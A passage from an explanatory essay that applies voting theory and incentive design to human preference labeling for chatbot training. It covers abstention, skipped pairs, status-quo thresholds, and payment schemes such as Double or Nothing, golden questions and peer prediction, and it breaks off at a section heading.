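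When people may abstain, those with weaker evidence vote less often, and everyone who votes reports their evidence honestly. In one example where voting is free, the evidence is right 90% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. Allowing abstention raises the accuracy of groups of five to 15 people by about 3%. When voting is costly, the share of people who vote falls toward zero as the group grows, but the number of voters keeps rising and the better option almost always wins. This result requires some people to have voting costs close to zero. If nobody does, Krishna and Morgan recommend lowering the cost of voting instead of making it compulsory.

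*Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* argues that forcing uninterested people to vote may also produce random votes. Suppose 1,000 interested people split 520 to 480 and 9,000 others must vote but choose at random. The option with 520 interested supporters would win only about two thirds of the time. Voluntary voting also lets people stay home if they hardly care about the result. Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear voting rules*, find that when voting costs are small, letting people abstain raises welfare under rules that would be best if everyone had to vote.

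These results conflict less than they seem to. Krasa and Polborn treat paying voters as equivalent to lowering the cost of voting, so their results and those of Krishna and Morgan support much the same policy for large groups. A developer can follow it by making feedback quick to give. The main risk is making feedback easier for one side than for the other.

### Meetings that attract the extremes

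A vote between two options records only which one a person prefers. When a group instead chooses a point on a scale, such as how blunt a chatbot should be, people with extreme views have more reason to take part.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, the decision is the average of the participants' preferred positions, and taking part is worth the effort only if it moves the decision by more than 0.15. Two people at 0 and two at 1 take part, so the decision is 0.5. A fifth person at 0.3 would move it only to 0.46, and one at 0 only to 0.4, so neither joins. If one of the participants at 0 left, the decision would move to 0.67, so the current participants have reason to stay. The meeting can remain at these four people, all at the extremes, even if the organizers invite a thousand.

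*Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) shows that, in general, few people take part and those who do hold extreme positions. When the group adopts the median position instead of the average, the outcome is likely to be random. A reply with the same title (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2004) corrects an error in one example, but moderates still stay away in all of that example's equilibria.

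Weninger and Turner (2004), in an empirical study also called *Meetings with costly participation*, examined public meetings about rules for a clam fishery on the US Atlantic coast. Firms that wanted extreme policies were much more likely to attend than firms that wanted moderate ones. Larger firms, firms closer to the meeting and firms with more influence were also more likely to attend.

When nearly indifferent people abstain, a vote between two answers can favor those with more at stake, but it does so reliably only if turnout rises with stakes at the same rate on both sides. The fishery data suggest that size and distance also affect who takes part, and neither justifies giving someone's view more weight.

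### Why voters do too little research

*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) explains why majority rule gives people too little reason to become informed. Research helps a voter only if their vote changes the outcome, which is unlikely in a large group. Even when one informed vote improves the decision for everyone, the voter who did the research gets only their own share of the benefit.

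Adding people can make a decision worse. Suppose several volunteers judge the same pair of answers, and a correct final label is worth $10 to each of them. Reading the answers costs $1 of effort and always reveals which is better. Volunteers who don't read abstain, and a coin flip decides if nobody reads. Reading is worth $5 to a volunteer if nobody else reads, and nothing otherwise. If all the volunteers read with the same probability, each must be indifferent between reading and abstaining, which requires a 20% chance that nobody else reads.

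| Volunteers | Chance that each one reads | Chance that the final label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 2% |
| 3 | 55% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 16% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 9.8% |

Condorcet's result differs because he took each voter's reliability as given, whereas here it depends on effort. If the volunteers could agree that one of them would always read, the label would always be right. A developer could achieve this by sending each pair to one volunteer and telling them that nobody else will judge it. When a careful reader can still be wrong, several readers are better than one, and the developer has to weigh the benefit of independent judgments against each volunteer's weaker incentive to read.

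The voting rule affects effort too. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, recounts Nicola Persico's 2004 finding that requiring a large majority is often a mistake, because it discourages members from gathering information. The best requirement depends on how precise the available information is. Akkar studies a committee that can also get information from a lobbyist who always wants the policy to pass. He proves that the best rule is to let the member who needs the most certainty before approving decide alone. The lobbyist then provides enough evidence that no member needs to do research, and no other voting rule leads to fewer wrong approvals or fewer wrong rejections. The result depends on having an outsider who will supply information to get the policy approved.

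### Paying people to predict the vote

Camara and colleagues propose asking people to predict a vote before they cast their own, and paying them for accuracy. In one version, called majority rule with betting, each member of a randomly chosen committee first predicts the share of votes for an option, then votes. The payments follow a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they really expect. The majority usually decides, but there is a small chance that one randomly chosen member's vote decides instead, so every vote might matter.

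Suppose that either 80% or 20% of well-informed people would prefer A, and the two cases are equally likely. The best prediction for someone who has done no research is 50%, with an average squared error of 0.09. Someone who studies the options and finds that they prefer A can infer that the 80% case is four times as likely as the 20% case, so their best prediction is 68%, with an average squared error of 0.058. If the developer deducts $31 times the squared error from each person's payment, doing the research raises the expected payment by about $1, which just covers $1 worth of effort.

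The payment rewards people for learning what others want, which they do by working out what they want themselves. If someone's own preference reveals nothing about other people's, they have no reason to do this research. But people's mistakes are then also unrelated, so the mistakes tend to cancel out in a large committee.

The method can also fail. In the example, if nobody else does research, their votes contain no information about what informed people want, so studying the options no longer improves a prediction. Camara and colleagues prove that their general method chooses the best option for the population in favorable equilibria. In all equilibria, it does no worse than choosing the option that looked best before anyone voted. In a related example about demand for a new product, they also show that giving people a little free information can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody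 learns more.

These guarantees apply to large committees and may require enormous payments, because the organizer doesn't know how much effort people need to learn their preferences. The simple majority-rule version also assumes that everyone's preference is equally strong and that each person learns their preference fully or not at all. For now, the proposal is better suited to a small panel deciding an important question than to thousands of routine comparisons.

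### Volunteers and paid raters

Volunteers who rate chatbot answers resemble voters in these models. A single rating is very unlikely to change how a developer trains the chatbot, so people probably rate answers because they enjoy it, want to help or are annoyed. Their motives may differ from one answer to another.

Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with answer A and 80% with answer B, and 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up. Answer A touches on a sensitive subject, so 10% of its dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, compared with 2% for B. Out of 10,000 users who see each answer, A gets 90 positive clicks and 100 negative ones, while B gets 80 positive and 40 negative. A developer who compared the shares of positive clicks would prefer B, by 67% to 47%, although more users were satisfied with A, and collecting more clicks in the same way would not correct this error.

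A developer could instead ask a random sample of users for a one-click rating and record how many ignore the request. If most people respond, the result can't be far from the truth. If few do, the developer could offer part of the sample a larger reward and check whether the ratings change. A change would suggest that willingness to respond is related to what people think of the answer.

Public model comparisons are harder to correct because visitors choose to come to the site. People who enjoy testing AI models probably mind voting less than most chatbot users do, and they may prefer different answers. Weighting visitors by how they use chatbots would help only if the people who stay away prefer the same answers as visitors with similar habits.

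Wages compensate paid raters for taking part whether or not their labels are pivotal. Unlike volunteers, they therefore have no reason to drop out as the group grows, and we have no particular reason to expect extreme views among them. But a per-label wage gives them no reason to read carefully, whereas a volunteer who cares about the result has at least a small one.

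## What a missing label should count for

A developer who lets raters skip pairs has to decide what a skipped pair contributes to training. If raters skip for reasons unrelated to the answers, such as the end of a shift, the developer can train on the remaining labels alone. If raters mostly skip hard pairs, each skip is evidence that the pair is hard. And if a wrong change would do a lot of harm, the developer may want to count a skip against the change, as an abstention counts in a legislature that requires a majority of all its members.

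### When silence cancels out

A skip drops out of the log-odds rule, as in the method of Li and colleagues, if the rater is equally likely to skip whichever answer is correct. Bonald and Combes (2018), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, prove that the rule is then still the best one. In their model, each rater answers with probability α. They use p for the probability of error, but here p is still the rater's reliability:

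| Rater's response | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better | Effect on the odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | αp | α(1 − p) | Multiplies them by p/(1 − p) |
| Chooses B | α(1 − p) | αp | Multiplies them by (1 − p)/p |
| Skips | 1 − α | 1 − α | None |

Skips still cancel if α differs between raters or between pairs, as long as it doesn't depend on which answer is better.

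Suppose, however, that a rater is reluctant to endorse blunt answers, and skips 40% of pairs where the blunter answer is better but only 20% of pairs where the gentler one is. A skip now doubles the odds that the blunt answer is better, so it is as informative as a label from someone who is right two thirds of the time. The skipping also changes how much the rater's labels should count. If the rater is right on 80% of the pairs they answer, a label for the gentle answer favors it by 5.3 to 1, while a label for the blunt answer favors it by only 3 to 1. A developer can detect this pattern by comparing the rater's skip rates for the two kinds of pair, using test pairs where the better answer is known.

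Even abstentions that cancel out leave developers with less data for estimating reliability from agreement. If two raters each independently answer half the pairs, they will both answer only a quarter of them, and developers can compare their labels only on that quarter. The guarantee that Bonald and Combes prove for their own estimates weakens even faster, requiring 16 times as many pairs if the response rate halves.

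### Silence as a sign of difficulty

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, analysed 2,999 consumer complaints that ten people had each sorted by type of product, with the option of abstaining. Individual raters answered between about 75% and 97% of the time. Overall, raters answered 97.2% of the time in the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a statistical classifier and 82.7% in the hardest tenth, so skips were about six times as common in the hardest tenth. An answer is much weaker evidence about difficulty than a skip, because raters answered most complaints in both groups.

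Raters may skip a pair of chatbot answers more often when the two are close in quality, but at the same rate whichever is slightly better. A skip is then evidence that the gap between their scores is small, but it isn't evidence for either answer, so it doesn't affect the vote.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan use this kind of evidence to choose which case to ask a rater about next. Let r be the chance that the rater answers, L the value of the label for improving the classifier, and S a measure of how much the rater's willingness to answer depends on what the classifier still has to learn. The value of asking is

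rL + r(1 − r)S

The factor r(1 − r) is zero when the rater is certain to answer or certain to skip, because the developer then learns nothing from seeing which happens. Suppose an easier case has r = 0.95 and L = 10, a harder case has r = 0.6 and L = 15, and S is 5 for both. If the developer counts only the labels it can expect to receive, the easier case is worth more (9.5 versus 9.0). If it also counts what it learns from whether the rater answers, the harder case is worth more (10.2 versus 9.7).

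This rule is for choosing cases, not raters. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan leave for future work how to divide cases among raters with different costs and accuracies.

The gains were small. After 300 initial queries and 600 more, the classifier's error rate was 23.1% with the full rule and 23.2% with a version that discounted labels only by the chance of an answer. Always asking about the most uncertain cases gave 23.5%, and choosing cases at random gave 24.7%. With only 150 extra queries, asking about the most uncertain cases worked best, at 24.6% compared with 25.8% for the full rule. Discounting for silence made no visible difference on the complaints, probably because raters answered most of them. It mattered more in a simulation where the rater seldom answered hard cases. The rater answered only about 20% of queries when asked about the most uncertain cases, compared with about 40% under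 the rules that allowed for silence.

The experiment kept the raters' real pattern of skipping but replaced their labels with the correct category from the benchmark, so it didn't test how the rule performs when the raters who answer hard cases get them wrong. Preference pairs also seldom come with a benchmark label.

A developer who wants to learn from skips should send raters some easy pairs as well as hard ones. If all the pairs are equally hard, the developer can't tell a rater who skips hard pairs from one who skips often regardless of difficulty. Raters may also skip long pairs to save time, so the developer should account for length separately, as Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan did for the complaints.

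### A threshold for change

The rule that Bonald and Combes derive chooses whichever answer has more total weight, because it treats the two answers symmetrically. Now suppose that one option is the status quo and the other is a change. Let q be the probability, before anyone votes, that the change is better. The change has the lower expected cost if

P(change is better, given the votes) × cost of a missed improvement > P(status quo is better, given the votes) × cost of a wrong change

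Dividing and taking logarithms, as in the derivation of the log-odds weights, gives

weight for change − weight against > ln((1 − q)/q) + ln(cost of a wrong change / cost of a missed improvement)

With even odds and equal costs, the right-hand side is zero and the rule is an ordinary weighted majority. If a wrong change costs ten times as much as a missed improvement, the right-hand side is ln 10, or 2.30. Raters of reliability 0.7 have a weight of 0.85 each, so the change needs a lead of three votes:

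| Raters who vote | Smallest winning vote for change | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 100% |
| 7 | 5–2 | 71% |
| 11 | 7–4 | 64% |
| 101 | 52–49 | 51% |

The effect is the same as adding 2.7 raters who always vote for the status quo. Abstentions help the status quo here, even though they don't count as votes for it, because the change needs the same lead from fewer voters.

Other rules in effect count an abstention as a vote against. *On weakly and strongly popular rankings* (2021) distinguishes a simple majority of the people who take a side from an absolute majority of all voters. If 45 of 100 voters favor a change, 35 oppose it and 20 abstain, the change has a simple majority but not an absolute one.

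Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that voters should always be able to choose the status quo, even when a group is ordering pizza and the status quo is to stay hungry. Otherwise, whoever draws up the ballot can rule it out in advance. They cite an example in which four of nine voters rank option c first, three rank a first, two rank b first, and everyone ranks the status quo second. Option c wins with four votes, although the other five voters prefer the status quo to c. Similarly, raters who must choose between two new chatbot answers cannot ask for the model to stay as it is.

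### Virtual votes for the status quo

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) studies how many extra votes the status quo should get in online votes when some people abstain and some votes may come from fake or duplicate accounts. Its Reality Enforcing rule adds virtual votes for the status quo and then takes a majority.

They judge the rule by two standards, safety and liveness. In its strictest form, safety means that a change wins only if most genuine voters, including the silent ones, prefer it. Liveness means that the genuine voters who take part can bring about a change if they all agree, even if every fake account votes against them. Adding virtual votes makes the rule safer but less live.

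To guarantee safety, the rule must add one virtual vote for the status quo for each silent person and one for each fake account. Suppose there are 100 genuine voters, 20 of whom are silent, and no fakes. With 20 virtual votes, a change needs 51 of the 80 votes cast. Even if all 20 silent people oppose it, 51 out of 100 is still a majority. If ten of the 80 votes instead come from fakes, leaving 90 genuine voters, the rule adds 30 virtual votes and a change needs 56 of the 80. At least 46 of those 56 votes must be genuine, which is a majority of 90.

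Let σ be the share of fakes and μ the share of silent people in the whole population. A change then needs votes from more than (1 + σ)/2 of the population, and the genuine voters who take part make up 1 − σ − μ. They can reach the threshold only if

3σ + 2μ < 1

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can provide both these levels of safety and liveness beyond this limit. One of their examples of a workable case, with 20% fake voters and 20% silent ones, falls just short, because in a population of 100 a change would need 61 votes and only 60 genuine voters take part.

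This guarantee is very demanding when turnout is low, and impossible once half the population is silent, even without fakes. Meir and colleagues mention a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. One virtual vote for each silent person would outnumber the real votes by 12 to 1, so nothing could change. A developer who applied the rule to thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks would have the same problem.

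The guarantee is demanding because it must hold even if every silent person opposes the change. If the people who vote are a random sample of all genuine voters and the population is large, the rule needs virtual votes only to offset fake voters. If there are no fake voters, an ordinary majority is enough. So before counting silence as opposition, a developer should find out whether silent users differ from those who respond.

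### What a skipped pair does to the trained model

A trained model has something like a status quo, because RLHF includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the usual version, a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, π(y) the trained model's probability and λ the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

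Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer. Setting this quantity equal for A and B gives

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

If A and B have equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the trained model keeps the starting model's odds between them. If the starting model gave A three times as often as B, the trained model does too. Both can still become rarer if a third answer has a higher score. Treating the starting model as a default option, as in voting, is an inference from this formula.

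If a skipped pair is dropped, other labels can still give its two answers different scores, so training can still change the model's behavior. Suppose every rater skips the comparison between A and B, but 70% prefer A to a third answer C and 60% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model then puts A 0.85 points above C and B 0.41 points above C, so A leads B by 0.44 points. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by about 83. Labels on similar answers to other prompts can also create a gap. Such a gap is useful if raters skipped for unrelated reasons, since the other labels are then the best evidence available.

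Open disagreement between raters does not guarantee equal scores either. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) reports that standard Bradley–Terry reward models do not account for differences between raters.

Labeling a skipped pair as a tie pulls the two scores together. By the formula above, this moves the trained model towards the starting model's odds, not towards giving both answers equally often. That makes sense if raters skipped because the answers were about equally good, but it introduces a bias if they skipped for unrelated reasons. For example, if 48 raters choose A, 12 choose B and 40 skip, the 60 labels imply a score gap of 1.39 points. Counting each skip as half a vote for each answer reduces the gap to 0.75.

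A developer who wants a stronger default could keep the two scores equal until the weighted vote passes a threshold like the one derived above. This would be a poor choice if the starting model often gets such pairs wrong, for instance by inventing drug doses. An expert's label is then more useful than the default, if the expert is reliable enough to justify the effort of labeling.

| What the developer does with a skipped pair | When it makes sense | Where the idea comes from |
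|---|---|---|
| Drops it | Skipping does not depend on which answer is better | Bonald and Combes prove that such skips cancel when combining votes; Christiano and colleagues dropped "can't tell" pairs |
| Labels it a tie | Raters skip because the answers are about equally good | *When Labelers Stay Silent* trains on "can't tell" as a tie |
| Sends it to an expert | Raters skip because they lack knowledge | An inference from the link between skips and difficulty found by Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan |
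| Keeps the starting model's odds | A wrong change costs much more than a missed improvement | An inference from voting rules that protect the status quo |

### Leaving disputed comparisons unranked

A developer could also decline to rank the answers instead of choosing a default. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts options into tiers and compares only options in different tiers. The user sets a dissent limit, the largest share of raters that any comparison may overrule. The limit must be below one half, so the method never overrules a majority.

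To build the tiers, the method counts how many raters do not strictly prefer B to A. If that number exceeds the dissent limit, B cannot rank above A. If A also cannot rank above B, the two share a tier. When such restrictions form a longer cycle, all the options in the cycle share a tier. In one example, five raters all prefer A and B to C and D but disagree about the order within each pair. With a dissent limit of zero, the method returns two tiers, A and B above C and D. Raising the limit to 40% produces a full ranking.

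The method treats a missing label as indifference, which counts against ranking either option above the other. Suppose three of five raters prefer A, one prefers B and one gives no label. A can rank above B only if the dissent limit is at least 40%, because the rater who gave no label counts as a dissenter. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that any comparison that passes this test would still hold whatever the missing labels turned out to be.

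They also tested the method on labels of whether chatbot conversations were toxic. They dropped the "unsure" labels, combined the remaining labels from five raters, and trained a small language model on the results. Measured against the five raters' own labels, the combined labels had an error rate of 28.2%, compared with 37.8% for a majority vote, with mistakes on toxic and benign conversations weighted equally. Many raters also disagreed with an in-house expert, so sending a disputed pair to an expert may just replace the raters' values with the expert's. Because the study dropped the "unsure" labels, it can't show whether treating them as indifference would have helped.

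The method doesn't rank answers within a tier, but they may still differ in quality. A reward model can't leave answers unranked, because it gives every answer a score. A developer who used tiers to prepare training data would still have to drop the unranked pairs or train on them as ties, with the effects described above.

The method also needs far more labels per pair than most preference datasets have. If a project has 40 raters but only two label each pair, the other 38 count as dissenters and every answer ends up in a single tier. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method impractical for large, sparse datasets. They suggest adding assumptions about how likely the missing preferences are, but those assumptions would depend on why the raters were silent.

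## Paying for effort and honest abstention

For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who help train chatbots. One had used AI to do work for OpenAI, against the rules, and shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and were fired for it. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Like a voter who doesn't expect to be pivotal, this contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but unlike the voter, was paid to take part.

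A few anonymous accounts can't show how common such behavior is. Liu and colleagues cite work that found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, though some of that noise may be honest disagreement. High pay alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, some assignments reportedly pay more than $50 an hour. Such a wage gives raters a reason to keep the job, but it encourages careful reading only if careless raters are likely to lose it.

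If raters are more careful when they are paid more, the developer can partly buy reliability. Suppose a careful reading always finds the better answer. A rater who reads 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest is right 70% of the time, and one who reads 80% is right 90% of the time. A majority vote needs nine independent raters of reliability 0.7 to reach 90% accuracy, so a bonus that makes one rater read twice as many pairs can replace eight extra labels. The bonus also raises that rater's log-odds weight from 0.85 to 2.20, so weights estimated under one pay scheme may be wrong under another.

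### The price of a careful label

A flat fee per label doesn't reward reading, so suppose the developer pays a bonus only for correct labels. Reading a pair of answers costs the rater 40 cents of effort and always reveals the better one, while a guess is right half the time. Reading then raises the chance of earning the bonus from 50% to 100%, so the bonus must be at least 80 cents to cover the effort.

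The developer knows the correct answer to only a few pairs. If one pair in 20 is a test and raters can't tell which, the bonus for each correct test answer has to be $16. A careful rater then earns an average of 80 cents per pair, twice the cost of the effort, and a rater who guesses every time earns an average of 40 cents per pair for no effort. Much of the theory of paying raters is about reducing what guessers earn without discouraging careful work.

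### Double or Nothing

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule for tasks in which workers may skip questions. The developer hides G test questions at random among the others and chooses a threshold T, the confidence below which workers should skip. The bonus starts at a small amount. Each correct test answer multiplies it by 1/T, each skipped test leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. If M is the largest possible bonus and a worker gets C tests right and none wrong, the worker receives

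M × T^G × (1/T)^C

If a worker has probability p of getting a question right, answering it multiplies their expected bonus by p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T. Skipping it leaves the expected bonus unchanged, so answering pays more on average when p is above T and less when p is below T. If the worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent, this holds for every question, whatever the worker does on the others.

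In Shah and Zhou's example, T is one half and there are three tests, so the bonus starts at 10 cents and can double three times to 80 cents. That threshold would be useless for preference labels. With only two answers, a rater is always at least 50% sure of the more likely one, so skipping would never be better than guessing. In the earlier two-rater example, the best threshold was two-thirds. A developer who wanted raters to skip when they are less sure than that would multiply the bonus by 1.5 for each correct answer.

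A simpler rule adds up separate payments for each test, paying a fixed amount for a correct answer and a share T of that amount for a skip. It encourages skipping at the same threshold but pays idle raters far more. With five tests, a largest bonus of $100 and T = 2/3, the average bonuses are:

| What the rater does on the tests | Double or Nothing | Separate payments |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all five, each with a 90% chance of being right | $59.05 | $90.00 |
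| Skips all five | $13.17 | $66.67 |
| Guesses on all five | $3.13 | $50.00 |

Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule encourages skipping at exactly the right threshold while also paying the minimum to anyone whose attempted test answers are all wrong. At confidence T, a worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay for skipping

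Suppose a worker gets one test wrong and skips the rest. All their attempted answers are wrong, so the bonus is zero. Now suppose they answer one of the skipped tests. The right-hand side of the equation is the bonus they would have got by skipping it, which is zero. Bonuses can't be negative, so both terms on the left must also be zero, and the worker gets nothing even if the new answer is right. Repeating the argument for each remaining test shows that one error always wipes out the bonus. They also prove that, for a given maximum payment, no other rule with the right threshold pays less on average to people who guess.

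Shah and Zhou treat a rater's confidence as given, but the rule also affects how much a rater reads. Suppose the five tests in the table are hidden among 100 pairs, and reading a pair raises the rater's confidence from 50% to 90%. If reading costs 40 cents per pair, a rater who reads everything nets $19.05 on average, while one who skips everything gets $13.17. At 50 cents per pair, reading everything nets only $9.05, so the rater does better to skip everything. Reading only some of the pairs is never best here, because each correct answer multiplies what the others earn. The rule therefore strongly rewards raters who are already careful, but may do little to get an idle rater to start reading.

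It also punishes honest mistakes heavily. The careful rater in the table has a 41% chance of losing the whole bonus, which would rise to 88% with 20 tests. Shah and Zhou assume that workers care about average pay, because people who complete tens or hundreds of small tasks a day quickly earn close to the average. This assumption is less convincing for a contractor whose bonus depends on one long batch.

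Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their nine tasks involved labeling images and recognizing text and speech. In each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer and couldn't skip, 35 could skip under the multiplicative rule, and 35 could also state how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, at a similar or lower total cost. Skipping leaves fewer labels, so they also took majority votes among three to eleven workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The skipping group's votes had fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or fewer.

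The results are promising, but the experiment changed the answer options and the payment rule together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the skip button. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the payment rule after such a short exposure. Every question also had a correct answer.

### Golden questions for preference pairs

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, looked for tests that would work on preference data, where many pairs have no known answer. They argue that these tests, which they call golden questions, should have answers that almost everyone agrees on and should look like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they select the pairs where an existing reward model's predictions are most certain, and they suggest that experts then filter the list.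 On most of the six datasets they examined, the predictions in the most certain tenth matched human labels more than 90% of the time.

The researchers compared golden questions with a common survey technique, which is to hide an instruction such as "Please select the first option" in the task. The experiment used 90 raters from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The researchers split the raters into those who passed every test and those who failed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the other pairs. The difference was larger with golden questions, probably because raters can easily spot an explicit instruction and pass without reading anything else.

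Golden questions can therefore help a developer decide which raters to keep or reward. The comparison doesn't show that a bonus made anyone read more carefully, since the careful raters may have been careful anyway. Measuring accuracy on the other pairs also means treating one answer to each as correct, so a careful rater with unusual tastes could score badly.

Golden questions must have clear answers, which creates another problem. A rater who skims may recognize obviously bad answers, and so pass every golden question, but still guess on close pairs, where careful labels give the developer the most information about the scores.

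Using only easy test pairs also undermines the incentive to skip honestly. Double or Nothing works because any pair might be a test. A rater who notices that all the tests are easy can guess or skip on hard pairs without affecting the bonus. For factual questions, a developer can fix this by including some hard pairs that an expert has checked, such as two proofs, one of which contains an error. Test questions can't fix it when raters disagree about how blunt an answer should be.

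Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to about a hundred golden questions, because raters can exploit a small set. Raters who share notes can learn which questions keep appearing. Raters who paste the answers into a chatbot don't need to identify the golden questions, since a pair that a reward model is certain about is probably also easy for a chatbot.

### Paying for agreement with other raters

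Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, so it doesn't require known correct labels. The simplest version pays two raters whenever they agree. But if both always choose the first answer, they agree every time and collect the full payment without reading the answers.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule that removes this reward. Two raters judge one pair in common, and each also judges a pair that the other doesn't see. The developer gives each rater a point if their labels match on the common pair, and takes away a point if their labels match on the two pairs they judged separately. Those two pairs contain different answers, so the rate at which the labels match on them shows how often the two raters would match anyway.

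Suppose one rater always answers "A" and the other reads carefully and answers "A" on 70% of pairs. They match on 70% of common pairs and on 70% of unrelated ones, so the first rater's average score is zero. If both always answer "A", both rates are 100% and the score is still zero. The table shows what happens if the developer shuffles the answers, so that the better one and the longer one each appear as "A" half the time:

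| What the two raters do | Match on the common pair | Match on unrelated pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read, and each is right 90% of the time | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| One reads and the other guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always answer "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If reading costs a rater 40 cents, a payment of $1.25 per point just covers the cost when the other rater also reads. Reading earns nothing when the other rater guesses, so if everyone guesses, no rater has a reason to start reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is also an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays the raters more.

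Their proof assumes that raters have no other signal in common, but raters can all see which answer is longer. Choosing that answer takes almost no effort and, as the last row of the table shows, pays more than careful reading, because careful readers sometimes disagree. Two raters who consult the same chatbot could earn just as much if it gave them the same verdicts. An agreement bonus might therefore have rewarded the contractors in Cox's report, who were fired for using AI.

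Jens Witkowski and others (2013) used fines to discourage low-ability people from taking part. In their model, people compare two items and differ in how often they identify the better one when they try. Suppose a rater earns $1 for agreeing with a peer of reliability 0.9 and loses $1 for disagreeing. A rater who reads the items and is right with probability p earns an average of $0.80 × (2p − 1). If the rater values the effort of reading at 40 cents, reading is worthwhile only when p is above 0.75. Less reliable raters do better to stay away, and guessers earn nothing on average. Without the fine, guessers would make 50 cents per pair. But Shah and Zhou note that crowdsourcing platforms allow payments but not penalties, so the developer might have to take fines out of other earnings or a deposit.

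Researchers have since adapted peer prediction to training data for chatbots. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose both how hard to work and whether to report honestly. They propose a framework for pairwise feedback, called Acyclic Peer Agreement, and three properties that such a scheme should have, which concern effort, honest reporting and equilibria in which raters are uninformed. They say they hope to prove that their framework has all three.

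### Agreement on rankings

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to rewarding plain agreement but ask raters for rankings. Two raters each gain a point for every pair of items they put in the same order and lose one for every pair they put in opposite orders. Four answers form six pairs, so if two raters' rankings differ on only one pair, each rater scores 5 − 1 = 4.

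Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other usually discourages them from reporting an unpopular judgment. In Chen and colleagues' example, a reviewer thinks a paper is weak but marks it "acceptable" because they expect nearly everyone else to do so. Comparisons are different if raters have no reason to favor either item before reading. A rater who then decides that A is better has reason to think other raters are more likely to prefer A too. The method requires this to hold for every pair, even given everything else the rater has learned. Several standard models of noisy rankings meet this condition, including some in which certain raters are much noisier than others.

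When this condition holds and the other raters are honest, a rater who ranks honestly is at least as likely to reach any given score as one who ranks falsely. Chen and colleagues prove this by turning a false ranking into the honest one, repeatedly swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison and improves the rater's chances. The result applies to raters who dislike risk and raters who only want to reach the minimum score for being rehired, whereas many earlier schemes assume that raters care only about average pay.

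Raters could still collude by all ranking the answers in the order they appear on screen. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater. They prove that if strategies can't depend on how the answers are numbered, no strategy pays more on average than honesty, and only reversing every ranking pays as much. But shuffling doesn't hide which answer is longest, and rephrasing does so only if it changes the lengths. In experiments with simulated raters and an existing dataset of sushi preferences, payments tracked the quality of reports better than under the other schemes tested. The experiments didn't include people trying to maximize their pay.

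### Agreement pay and minorities

Peer prediction has the same weakness as weighting raters by agreement, but the damage is harder to repair. In the earlier example, a fifth of raters hold the opposite preference to everyone else on disputed pairs, and all raters follow their own preference 90% of the time. On a disputed pair, a minority rater's honest label matches a randomly chosen peer's 31% of the time, while the opposite label would match 69% of the time. If raters receive $1 for agreement and are fined $1 for disagreement, the minority rater loses an average of 38 cents by labeling honestly and would gain the same amount by lying.

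If the minority raters work this out and label as the majority does, 90% of all labels favor the majority's answer, up from 74%. The formula that earlier recovered the true 80–20 split from noisy labels would then give 100–0. If a developer gives honest minority labels too little weight, someone can reanalyse them later with different weights, but reweighting can't recover the minority's view from labels that raters falsified for money.

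The developer could compare minority raters only with one another, and their honest labels would then match 82% of the time. But the developer would need to know each rater's group before paying anyone. If pay depended on the group, raters would also have a reason to claim to belong to whichever group they found easiest to imitate. Agreement pay is therefore best kept for questions of fact and for other questions where the developer has good reason to think raters are judging the same thing.

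### Checking raters against themselves

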